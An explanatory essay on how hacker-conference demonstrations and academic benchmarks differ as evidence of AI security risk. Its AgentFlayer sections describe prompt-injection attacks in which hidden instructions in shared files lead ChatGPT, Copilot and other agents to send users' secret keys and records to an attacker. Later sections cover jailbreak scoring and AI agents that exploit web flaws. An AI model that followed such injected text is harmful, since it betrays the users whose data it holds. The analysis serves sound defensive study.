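# Hacker-conference demonstrations, academic benchmarks and beliefs about AI security risk

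## What a demonstration shows and what a benchmark measures

The public learns about security flaws in AI systems mainly from demonstrations and benchmarks. In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a real or realistic system and shows the attack working, usually in a talk, a video or a written report. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare several systems. Many of the best-known demonstrations come from Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences held in Las Vegas each August. Most benchmarks come from academic papers by machine-learning researchers. Companies, journalists and regulators use both to judge how dangerous a flaw is, but the two often seem to conflict.

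Much of the disagreement between demonstrations and benchmarks is only apparent, because they support different claims. A demonstration supports the claim that at least one attack worked on a particular version of a system on a particular day. A benchmark gives *k* successes in *n* attempts on a fixed set of tasks, from which readers estimate the success rate for a wider class of attacks. One success is enough to prove that an attack can work, and no number of failures can disprove it. Estimating a rate takes many attempts and a clear account of what those attempts sample.

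A demonstration at Black Hat in August 2025 shows how narrow an existence claim is. Researchers from the security firm Zenity attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT through a new feature that let it read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the attack made ChatGPT search a victim's files for sensitive information and send it to the attacker, without the victim clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw after learning of it. The demonstration proved that the flaw existed in a product people were using that summer. It did not show how often the attack would have worked across many users and files, and it is no evidence about the repaired version.

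### The vocabulary of flaws and attacks

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) defines vulnerabilities as flaws in software code that attackers may exploit to compromise an information system. That definition fits AI systems less well. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, points out in the web edition of *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that an AI system's flaws may also lie in its training data, its training algorithm or the model itself. One CERT/CC case concerned every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model to reduce its errors, because an attacker can craft inputs that such a classifier will mislabel. No single vendor was responsible, so it was unclear whom to notify.

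A proof of concept is the minimum code or set of steps that shows how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Some disclosures include one and others don't, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the two agree on a publication date. CERT/CC says they typically leave out the proof of concept to slow down anyone who wants to copy the attack. As a result, outsiders often cannot check the claim. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A publicly known flaw may get a CVE, an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The entry identifies the flaw, while a separate severity score rates how much harm the flaw could do.

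Prompt injection and jailbreaks both exploit the way language models respond to text, but they have different victims. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a document or an email, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The user is usually the victim, as in Zenity's demonstration. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, who prompts a model to do what its safeguards should block.

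Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Anyone who does it needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The US standards agency NIST similarly sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Whether a result matters often depends on the threat model. An attack that works only for someone who already controls the victim's account is a much smaller problem than one that works for any stranger with an email address.

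The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies of jailbreaks generally count goals rather than attacks, and that they differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. In one published comparison on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, a new jailbreak method scored 0.89 and an established one scored 0.31. The established method was scored on one response per goal, while the new method was effectively counted as meeting a goal if any of 392 responses met it. Even if each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap may be due more to the counting than to the method.

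Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as producing text), counts a leak only when evidence shows that private information reached someone with no right to it. An agent's statement that it disclosed the information is not enough. Testers must judge failures just as carefully, because an attack that timed out or never reached its target doesn't show whether the system would have resisted it.

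### How the conferences choose what to show

Black Hat is the more corporate of the two Las Vegas events. Black Hat (2019) advertised four days of hands-on training, two days of talks called Briefings, and a hall for vendors. A review board evaluates every proposal, and Black Hat says sponsors cannot buy a Briefing. Black Hat's submission form for its December 2026 European edition requires speakers to explain what is new in their work, whether they have told the vendor, and how they will stay neutral if their employer sells a related product. Speakers who plan a demo must describe what the audience will see "that proves your findings hold up", but the form has no field for how often the attack works.

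DEF CON's reviewers rely more openly on their own taste. *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board* (Highwiz, 2018) describes a volunteer board of 16 general reviewers and six specialists, who worked with two staff members. Reviewers could see one another's votes and the names of submitters who had not chosen anonymity. They argued at length and routinely asked whether a talk was right for DEF CON, so they could reject good work that was better suited to a developers' conference. Jericho (2018), who kept the board's statistics, counted 551 submissions that year, of which 107 (19%) were accepted and 216 had also gone to Black Hat. Around the main stages, volunteer groups run themed areas called villages. The AI Village of August 2026 offered talks, posters, live demos and competitions.

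The main academic security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, NDSS and ACM CCS. Their counterparts in AI include NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. All of them select by peer review, in which other researchers judge a full written paper. The papers they accept can make existence claims as well as estimates. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that an attack paper need only show that something can break, whereas readers expect a defence to hold everywhere. Much academic security research therefore makes the same kind of claim as a Black Hat talk. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Demos and Posters* also invites live demos at an academic meeting on offensive security. Conversely, in 2025 a researcher from the AI company Anthropic presented its Claude model's rankings in seven hacking competitions at the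 Las Vegas conferences, as Goldman reported.

### A clean score and a working attack

A benchmark and a demonstration can give different results without anyone having made a mistake. For example, a team might make 100 independent attack attempts on an AI assistant, none of which succeeds, giving a benchmark score of 0%. A week later, a researcher might make the same assistant leak a file on stage.

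If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. For 100 attempts, the bound is 2.95%. The rule of three, 3/*n*, gives almost the same answer, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for weighing claims that a drug is safe because nobody in the trial fell ill. A system that stops all 100 attempts could therefore still fail about once in every 33.

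If the true success rate is 1%, a run of 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of producing no successes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Three hundred attempts is not many for someone preparing a conference demonstration, and the audience may see only one that worked.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean run or a single failure should shift a reader's belief. Its example is a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54. Both are weak evidence, though the failure is stronger. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the clean run is the stronger evidence.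 It cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold, and even a run with one failure cuts them about sevenfold, because a rate of 1% should produce around five failures.

This calculation requires knowing how many attempts were made, which a conference audience usually does not know. The demonstration is more useful for judging whether the system can fail in this way at all. By Kaur's formula, a reproduced attack with a 1% chance of being a false alarm multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 100. When failures are rare, a clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, because a vulnerable system would very probably have passed too.

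### Attackers do not sample at random

All of this arithmetic treats the attempts as independent, like tosses of the same coin. Benchmark prompts are not fully independent, because their writers often produce them in families from a few templates. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics. With ten families of ten prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 100 prompts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. That would raise the upper bound in the worked example from 3% to between 5% and 6%, although the correction is rough.

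The assumption fails outright for human attackers, because they choose each attempt based on the result of the last. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or a new random seed.

An average attack success rate of 1% can describe two very different systems. In one, every attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, because the model's responses vary. In the other, one attack in a hundred works every time and the rest never work. Both systems would get about the same score on a large enough random sample of attacks, each tried once. But an attacker facing the second system has to find the working attack only once. After that, it works every time for that attacker and anyone they tell, while the score on a benchmark that omits it stays at zero. Kaur shows that a clean result on one mix of attacks doesn't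 limit the failure rate on a different mix unless something links the two. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, further increase the difference between the benchmark score and attackers' actual success rate. Conversely, a benchmark full of expert attacks will overstate how often an ordinary fraudster succeeds.

### From a success rate to a risk

Even with an exact success rate, estimating risk requires knowing how often people try the attack, what each attempt costs them and how much harm a success does. In the simplest form, expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the average harm per success. The benchmark score and the demonstration stay the same however many attempts people make. But at a success rate of 1%, fifty attempts a year produce on average one success every two years, while a million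 automated attempts a year produce ten thousand successes a year.

The time and money an attack takes matter because they largely determine the number of attempts. Sven Cattell, an organiser of the AI Village, wrote in a DEF CON report quoted in Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* that the goal is "to make any such break expensive and short lived", not to achieve perfect security. On this view, defences can improve while a benchmark score stays flat, if attacks that once took an afternoon now take a month and stop working within days.

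A good demonstration offers some evidence about an attack's difficulty and harm, since it may show how much effort the attack took and what the attacker gained. Neither demonstrations nor benchmarks measure how many people will attempt an attack. People building threat models usually have to guess that number, and product makers have tended to guess low. CERT/CC found that many makers of internet-connected devices drastically underestimated how hostile their products' environments would be, and it expected AI developers to repeat the mistake.

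## The case for demonstrations on real products

Many security researchers trust a working attack on a shipped product more than any test score, because it shows that the attack is possible. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security*, an essay on how hackers helped create the security industry, that software companies in the 1990s often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical". The L0pht, a hacker group in Boston, took "make the theoretical practical" as its motto. When Zenity (2025) announced attacks on AI assistants, its co-founder Michael Bargury called them "working exploits" and said there was nothing theoretical about them.

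A demonstration also covers the whole product, whereas many benchmarks test only the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a test may still leak data once a company connects it to email, files and customer records. Bargury's co-presenter, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, said at Black Hat in 2025 that developers often filter what enters and leaves an AI agent, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools", according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Other flaws lie outside the model, so testing its answers would not reveal them. At the same conference, the security firm Wiz presented a flaw in Nvidia software that cloud companies use to run AI programs. The flaw could have exposed customers' data and private models in 37% of cloud environments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025).

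Demonstrators also believe that vendors respond better to publicity than to private reports, and that some don't accept private reports. Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security complained at Black Hat 2025 that AI makers say they take security seriously but "provide no way to report vulnerabilities".

Finally, demonstrators see attacking a system as a way to defend it. *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column whose writers also wrote the manual *Hacking Exposed*, recommended "securing your site by breaking into it", an idea it credited to the researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema. Sharbat gave companies almost the same advice in 2025: "Go hack yourself before anyone else does."

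### Why hackers went public

Demonstrations on real products grew out of frustration with reporting flaws privately. By the 1990s, the people finding flaws included students, consultants and journalists outside the small circle of experts who shared such information privately. A columnist in CSO Magazine (2005) recalled often hearing about people who had emailed a company about a flaw and received no reply.

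In November 1993, Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list for discussing security flaws. It became a centre of the full disclosure movement, whose supporters wanted to publish flaws in detail so that users could protect themselves and vendors would feel pressure to act. CERT/CC's advisories were vague by comparison. The first reply on Bugtraq, from a mathematician at the University of Florida, praised a post for giving details "without a bunch of legal noise". Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman tell this history in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), which draws on dozens of interviews and archival material, and in an abridged version, *From subversives to CEOs*.

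Microsoft became the movement's main target. In March 1997, the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed weak password protection in Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a more secure alternative to Unix. Microsoft replied that the problem was "not a security flaw". That summer, a Microsoft director interrupted a critical talk at Black Hat to dispute a technical point, and Microsoft employees then had dinner with three of the company's critics. One of the critics, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, left convinced that the company had forced its staff to attend.

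Black Hat was new. Jeff Moss, the founder of DEF CON, created it because governments and companies refused to send employees to a hacker convention. A speaker on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) recalled that it offered the same talks in a different venue, for about $2,000 instead of $50. The higher price helped bring the vendors and their customers into the audience.

The demonstrations became more theatrical. In 1998 a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program that let people with little skill take control of Windows computers. The group launched its successor at DEF CON with music and strobe lights, according to The Outline. By 2002, Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's "highest priority", and the company was hiring hackers. Goerzen and Coleman credit the campaign with damaging Microsoft's reputation until it changed course. That is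 plausible, but their account relies heavily on the hackers' own recollections, and real attacks may have mattered as much as the demonstrations. Gates's announcement also followed the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft software.

Full disclosure had critics inside the security industry from early on. In *Script Kiddiez Suck*, a keynote at Black Hat, Marcus Ranum (2000) called for a change in how researchers disclose flaws. Script kiddies are unskilled attackers who use tools that other people wrote. According to a column in Information Security Magazine (2001), Ranum argued that disclosure had created an army of them without improving security, and that many flaws "are researched and discovered for the purpose of being disclosed". A columnist for a USENIX magazine pointed out that ordinary users could not watch Bugtraq around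 the clock. Attacks sometimes began within minutes of a tool's release, so the columnist wanted researchers to warn users two or three weeks ahead.

In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, a L0pht member known as Weld Pond gave the group's answer to Ranum. Weld Pond had "no doubt" that some flaws would have stayed open for many months without the prospect of publication, and added that vendors responded very differently to researchers who had no intention of going public. This was one hacker's experience, but even people who disliked full disclosure came to similar conclusions. Securosis (2006), a security blog, conceded that full disclosure helps criminals and feeds researchers' egos, but still thought that many vendors would "ignore security without it".

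Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. It kept the threat of publicity, since researchers could still publish if a vendor failed to take the problem seriously. Most demonstrations at today's conferences follow some version of it. Full disclosure also helped to prompt the first bug bounties, which gave researchers a legal but insecure way to earn money from flaws. Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hackers for *Bounty Everything* (2022) and described the work as piecework, paid per bug on terms that vary greatly between companies. They warned that a badly designed programme could let companies keep releasing unfinished software and rely on insecure workers to find the problems.

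### The Jeep recall

In 2013, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with the brakes and steering of a Ford and a Toyota from a laptop plugged into the car. Both carmakers played down the result because the attacker had to be inside the vehicle. Two years later, Miller and Valasek disabled the transmission of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a highway in St Louis. The magazine published the story on 21 July 2015, and three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

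The sequence supports the demonstrators' case in two ways. Carmakers had objected to the 2013 work on the grounds that nobody could do it remotely, and a single success disproved that. The recall also came far faster than anything private contact had achieved. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for about nine months, and the company had already released a fix. But owners had to install it from a USB drive or take the car to a dealer, so many cars would probably have stayed vulnerable. The publicity seems to have added urgency to a response the company had already begun. Car safety law probably helped too, since US regulators can order a manufacturer to recall dangerous vehicles.

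### AgentFlayer, from discovery to coverage

Zenity's AgentFlayer research shows how the same process works for AI products. At Black Hat in 2024, the company's researchers showed how an outsider could turn Microsoft's Copilot assistant against its users. For 2025 they extended the work to several other assistants and agents, including ChatGPT, where they targeted the file-reading feature, Connectors.

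Bargury described the results in *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter sent after the talk. An attacker who knew only a victim's email address could gain control of the victim's current and future ChatGPT conversations. One video showed ChatGPT finding secret keys, which programs use like passwords, in the victim's Google Drive and sending them to the attacker. In another, ChatGPT recommended malicious software to a victim who had asked for help with code.

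The attack had limits that the shorter accounts left out. It could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. Zenity called it a "0click" attack because the victim did not have to make a mistake, such as opening a suspicious link. But the attack began when the victim asked ChatGPT to process the attacker's file, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*. The Decoder reported that an ordinary request for a meeting summary could be enough.

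OpenAI paid Zenity a $1,111 bounty for reporting the flaw. The newsletter reported only that the particular injection Zenity had used no longer worked, and The Decoder reported that the underlying method remained possible. The other vendors' responses varied widely.

| Product | What Zenity showed | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | It sent secret keys from a victim's files to the attacker | Fixed the flaw and paid $1,111 |
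| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | A customer-service agent handed over customer records | Fixed the flaw and paid $8,000 |
| Einstein (Salesforce) | It rerouted customers' messages through the attacker | Closed Zenity's report, then told the press it had fixed the flaw |
| Gemini (Google) | It gave a user the attacker's bank details instead of a supplier's | Closed Zenity's report, then told the press it had new defences |
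| Cursor (Anysphere), linked to the task tracker Jira | It sent a developer's secret keys to the attacker | Called it a known issue and advised users to limit connections |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | It sent a user a fraudulent link | Closed Zenity's report |

OpenAI and Microsoft had fixed the flaws in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio before the talk on 6 August 2025, so the talk itself did not cause those fixes, although the prospect of it may have helped. According to Bargury, the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Zenity had shown on stage a year earlier still worked, which counts against the view that publicity forces vendors to act.

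Zenity's account of the vendors' responses also needed correcting, which matters because audiences usually hear about a vendor's response from the person who attacked its product. SecurityWeek first reported, citing Zenity, that every vendor except OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot Studio team had marked the flaws "won't fix". Salesforce then told SecurityWeek, in answer to a reporter's questions, that it had fixed its flaw on 11 July, almost four weeks before the talk. Even Bargury's newsletter quoted Salesforce as saying its engineers were working on a fix.

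Coverage began at once. Ynet's *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* (2025) called the attack "a global first" that allowed full account takeover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed it in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025). The entry's explanatory note describes ChatGPT's use as "exploited to cause harm", although the event was a demonstration by researchers. Anyone counting real attacks from such a list would first have to remove entries like this one.

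In June 2026 Zenity reported another ChatGPT flaw, which OpenAI fixed within four days, according to Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek. That August Zenity returned to Black Hat with attacks on web browsers that have built-in AI agents. It reported that some vendors patched quickly and others treated the behaviour as intended.

### Who chose the target, and who is selling

The strongest objection to demonstrations is that the speaker chooses the target, the conditions and which attempt the audience sees. Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), the abstract of the AgentFlayer talk, promised attacks that were "in-and-out with a single prompt" but gave no count of failed prompts. Conferences may also reward polish over candour. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), who runs the training company PentesterLab, wrote after a season of European conferences that AI talks were filling the big rooms, and asked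 for "more talks about failures". He was writing about people who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, but speakers who attack AI products have the same reasons to omit their failures.

Some of the AgentFlayer results depended on conditions that Zenity had set. Zenity built the Copilot Studio agent that handed over customer records, modelling it on one used by the consulting firm McKinsey. SC Media reported that the Cursor attack relied on the user having let Cursor act without approval for each step, and on outsiders being able to file requests in the company's task tracker. Zenity tried to find out how common such conditions were, and found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents reachable from the internet and hundreds of the set-ups that the Cursor and Salesforce attacks needed. These figures show that real targets existed, but not how many of them would have exposed anything valuable.

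Many speakers also work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they show. Hackaday (2016) observed that security professionals make their names with conference talks instead of journal articles, and that the best talks and press coverage "command higher consultancy fees". Black Hat (2025) reported over 100 Briefings chosen by its review board and over 120 sponsored sessions at that year's conference. Because the board is independent, companies can't buy a Briefing, but they can use one to promote their products. Zenity's press release combined the findings with a pitch for its platform and the number of its exhibition booth. Its research page, *AgentFlayer* (2025), ends with an invitation to book a product demo. A year later, Zenity (2026) cited AgentFlayer when it announced $125 million in new investment, far more than the $1,111 from OpenAI.

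A commercial interest casts more doubt on some claims than on others. There is little reason to doubt that the ChatGPT attack worked, because OpenAI, which had every reason to deny it, paid a bounty and issued a fix. There is no comparable check on claims about how common such attacks are. Zenity's chief executive said in the press release that attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production", but the release included no example. Google, which has the opposite interest, told SecurityWeek that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice.

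Bargury argued that developers should stop relying on a model's trained refusals, which attackers can talk their way around, and set "hard boundaries" on what an agent can do. This advice also deserves caution, because Zenity sells software that it says enforces such boundaries. But people with less to gain gave similar advice. Rich Harang of Nvidia, which benefits when companies adopt AI, told the same conference to "assume the LLM is vulnerable" when designing a system.

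A successful attack is informative however many failed attempts the demonstrators leave out, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Real attackers discard their failures too. The omitted failures matter mainly for estimating how much effort the attack took, and therefore how many people could repeat it.

The reply is weaker on the speaker's choice of target and conditions. A success against an agent that acts without approval is little evidence about one that asks first. The claim that defenders must stop every attack at every point is also exaggerated, because an attacker who wants to steal files through an assistant has to reach it, make it search for the data and then get the data out. A defender who reliably blocks any one of these steps can prevent the theft, and Bargury's hard boundaries rest on the same idea.

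Researchers and criminals may also choose different flaws. A study of the bounty programmes for the Chromium and Firefox browsers found significant differences between the types of flaw that outside researchers reported and those that attackers exploited. It recommended steering researchers towards the flaws attackers were likely to use. Browsers are not AI assistants, but the finding suggests that a researcher's best attack may not be the one a criminal would pick.

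### The charge of stunt hacking

Security professionals use the term "stunt hacking" for demonstrations that attract more attention than they deserve. Valsmith (2015), in *Lets Call Stunt Hacking What it is, Media Whoring*, credited the term to the security researcher Dave Aitel. Valsmith, who worked in security, was reacting to news stories about hacked cars and aeroplanes, and complained that such research often reflected a poor understanding of how people use the technology. When the research was good, the hype obscured it. In Valsmith's account, security companies hoped the publicity would bring sales, and researchers hoped it would bring jobs and invitations to speak.

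Valsmith's post criticizing showy demonstrations made exceptions for Charlie Miller and for Barnaby Jack, who had made cash machines spill banknotes on stage at Black Hat in 2010. Two months after the post, Miller and Valasek disabled a Jeep in live traffic and faced similar criticism. The recall suggests that a demonstration can be both a stunt and a useful warning.

Alex Stamos, then Facebook's security chief, made a different complaint in the opening keynote at Black Hat in 2017. Stamos said that real adversaries do the simplest thing that works, while the industry concentrates on "the really sexy difficult problems" (ITPro, *Facebook CTO blasts security industry for focusing on 'stunt hacks'*). On this view, a technically sound demonstration can still mislead people about risk by drawing attention to attacks that nobody needs to use.

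Valsmith's criticism fits AgentFlayer only in part. The researchers clearly understood how ChatGPT worked in practice, since they attacked the product as OpenAI offered it and OpenAI fixed the flaw. The criticism applies better to the Copilot Studio and Cursor results, which depended on how a particular company had set up the tools. Hype was also a problem, as the claim of a "global first" shows. Most of the newsletter is a list of attacks with videos, although Bargury insisted that the talk was mainly about defence.

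Stamos's complaint is harder to apply to AI products, because attacks on them were not especially difficult in 2025. Speakers at Black Hat that year repeatedly compared them to the software of the 1990s, when basic mistakes left most programs open to attack. Bargury joked on stage that hacking them used to take a lot of effort. If these attacks are easy and profitable, criminals have good reason to adopt them, and early demonstrations were a timely warning. But if criminals can get the same data more easily with a stolen password, Stamos's point stands even for an easy attack. Google's remark that prompt injection was rare in practice supported the second possibility in August 2025, but a technique that is rare when researchers first show it may not stay rare.

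## The case for benchmarks

Zenity's AgentFlayer demonstrations showed that attacks worked on six products, but a buyer could not tell from them which product was safest, because Zenity had attacked each one differently. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks, so readers can compare systems with each other or with their earlier versions. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of skill at working with software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Two conference talks could not support such a comparison, although the 1.8-point gap may be too small to matter.

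A benchmark should also let outsiders check a result without trusting whoever reported it. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho argues that research speeds up when a field shares its data and code and competes on scored challenges. A researcher in such a field can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks it explains the rapid progress of AI better than any secret held by large companies. The cause is hard to isolate because computing capacity also grew, by about 10,000-fold worldwide in the smartphone era according to Donoho's own rough estimate.

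Third, a benchmark estimates how often each system fails, which a company needs to know when choosing between two assistants.

### From speech recognition to machine learning

Benchmarks began as a way to choose computers. By 1976 it was common to compare machines by running standard sets of mock programs on them, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). AI research had no such standard tests. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how the US defence research agency DARPA gave millions of dollars to a few leading laboratories with few conditions attached. In the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. During presentations they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", according to a history that Koch and Peterson quote. Many people watching a hacking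 demonstration similarly lack the expertise to judge it and rely on their impressions of the presentation.

Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol, and added: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." Most funding stopped. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show the agency what it was getting for its money. Each team would build a system to transcribe recordings it had not seen before. The team with the most words right would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. This approach became known as the Common Task Framework. Other histories give more credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM.

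Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's system followed rules that people had written. The company BBN entered a statistical model, a type that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rule-based one by a clear margin. The contest was scored by counting correct words, a crude measure that ignored which words mattered, but the results settled a dispute that had lasted for years.

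Frequent scoring also let researchers improve their systems in small steps instead of waiting for an occasional evaluation, which the computational linguist Kenneth Church considered a key benefit, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). Donoho recounts that early contestants repeatedly adjusted and resubmitted their models. Some later DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret. Donoho regards that as a serious departure, because the losers learned their rank but not how the winner's method worked.

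In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Contests spread to image recognition, and in 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet challenge, which drew much of the field to deep learning. Koch and Peterson write that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers who moved from machine learning to security already had a settled idea of what counted as a convincing result.

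### How researchers build a security benchmark

A security benchmark takes more work to set up than a speech contest, because the testers must build something to attack and decide what counts as a break-in. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building a test of how well AI agents can attack websites.

In CVE-Bench's threat model, the attacker is an AI agent that can reach a web application over a network and tries to damage it or steal from it. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the published description of a flaw that the application's owner has not yet fixed. In the "zero-day" setting, it gets no description and must find a flaw itself. The rules forbid guessing passwords by brute force and attacking the scoring system.

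The team then selected its tasks by fixed rules, which makes it harder to pick flaws that suit a particular conclusion. It considered every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept flaws in free, open-source web applications that it could reproduce. All had a "critical" severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The final set of 40 includes 12 flaws in content-management software such as WordPress and seven in AI applications. The sample still covers only one kind of software and six weeks of disclosures.

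For each flaw, the team built an isolated copy of the vulnerable application and then attacked it themselves. This reference attack rules out the possibility that an agent failed because the task was impossible. The work took between 5 and 24 hours per flaw, or between 200 and 960 hours for the whole set.

An automatic grader checks whether each attack succeeded. Zhu and colleagues defined eight outcomes that would count as success, such as crashing the site, logging in as its administrator or changing its database, and ran a program alongside each application to check for them. Automatic grading makes large numbers of attempts practical and doesn't rely on the judgment of people who may want an attack to succeed, though auditors later found that some of CVE-Bench's graders had passed attacks that failed. The grader also accepts any route to one of the eight outcomes. One of the three agent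 systems the team tested did better over five attempts without the descriptions than with them, because it sometimes found easier flaws than the ones the team had chosen.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 rounds of action per attempt and five attempts per task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in 59% of its attempts at ten long attack scenarios, but succeeded at least once on nine of them. The 59% figure is more relevant if defenders would catch an attacker after one failure, and the nine-in-ten figure if the attacker can keep trying.

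The last stage is to report a success rate, and sources disagree on the rates for CVE-Bench. The paper's abstract gives a top rate of 13%, which its introduction attributes to the one-day setting, but its results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. Daniel Kang, a co-author of the paper, put the zero-day and one-day rates at about 10% and 15% in a talk also called *CVE-Bench*. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on AI hacking agents, lists them as 10% and 12.5%. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so each success adds 2.5 percentage points, and the reported one-day rates range from five successes to ten.

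### The 87% claim

CVE-Bench was partly a response to earlier results from the same laboratory. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of real flaws when given their descriptions. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two widely used scanning tools exploited none.

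The 87% was 13 flaws out of 15. A standard 95% interval for that proportion (Wilson's method) runs from about 62% to 96%, but the calculation assumes that the 15 flaws were a random sample of some larger group, which they were not. The team took 14 from the CVE catalogue, choosing only flaws it could reproduce in open-source software, and added one from an academic paper because it was complex and severe. The interval therefore covers only the uncertainty that comes from small numbers, and leaves out the uncertainty about whether these flaws resembled others, which may be larger.

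The team also counted a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. If every flaw had been equally easy to exploit, five independent attempts would have succeeded at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92), so repetition alone could raise the lower figure to roughly the higher one.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but could exploit only one, or 7%. The agent was much better at exploiting a published flaw than at finding one, as the abstract made clear.

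The study was also hard to check or compare with others. The scanners could not run on several of the flaws, and Fang and colleagues acknowledged that such tools do not exploit flaws on their own, so the scanners' score of zero meant little. The researchers judged by hand whether each attack had succeeded. For ethical reasons, they left the agent's prompt out of the public version but offered it on request. In these respects the study resembled a demonstration. It was good evidence that GPT-4 could exploit some real flaws without human help, but weak evidence about what share it could exploit.

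Later authors repeated the number without giving all of its conditions. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, mentions the descriptions but not the sample of 15 or the five attempts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) leaves out all three and calls the scanners commercial products, though both were open-source.

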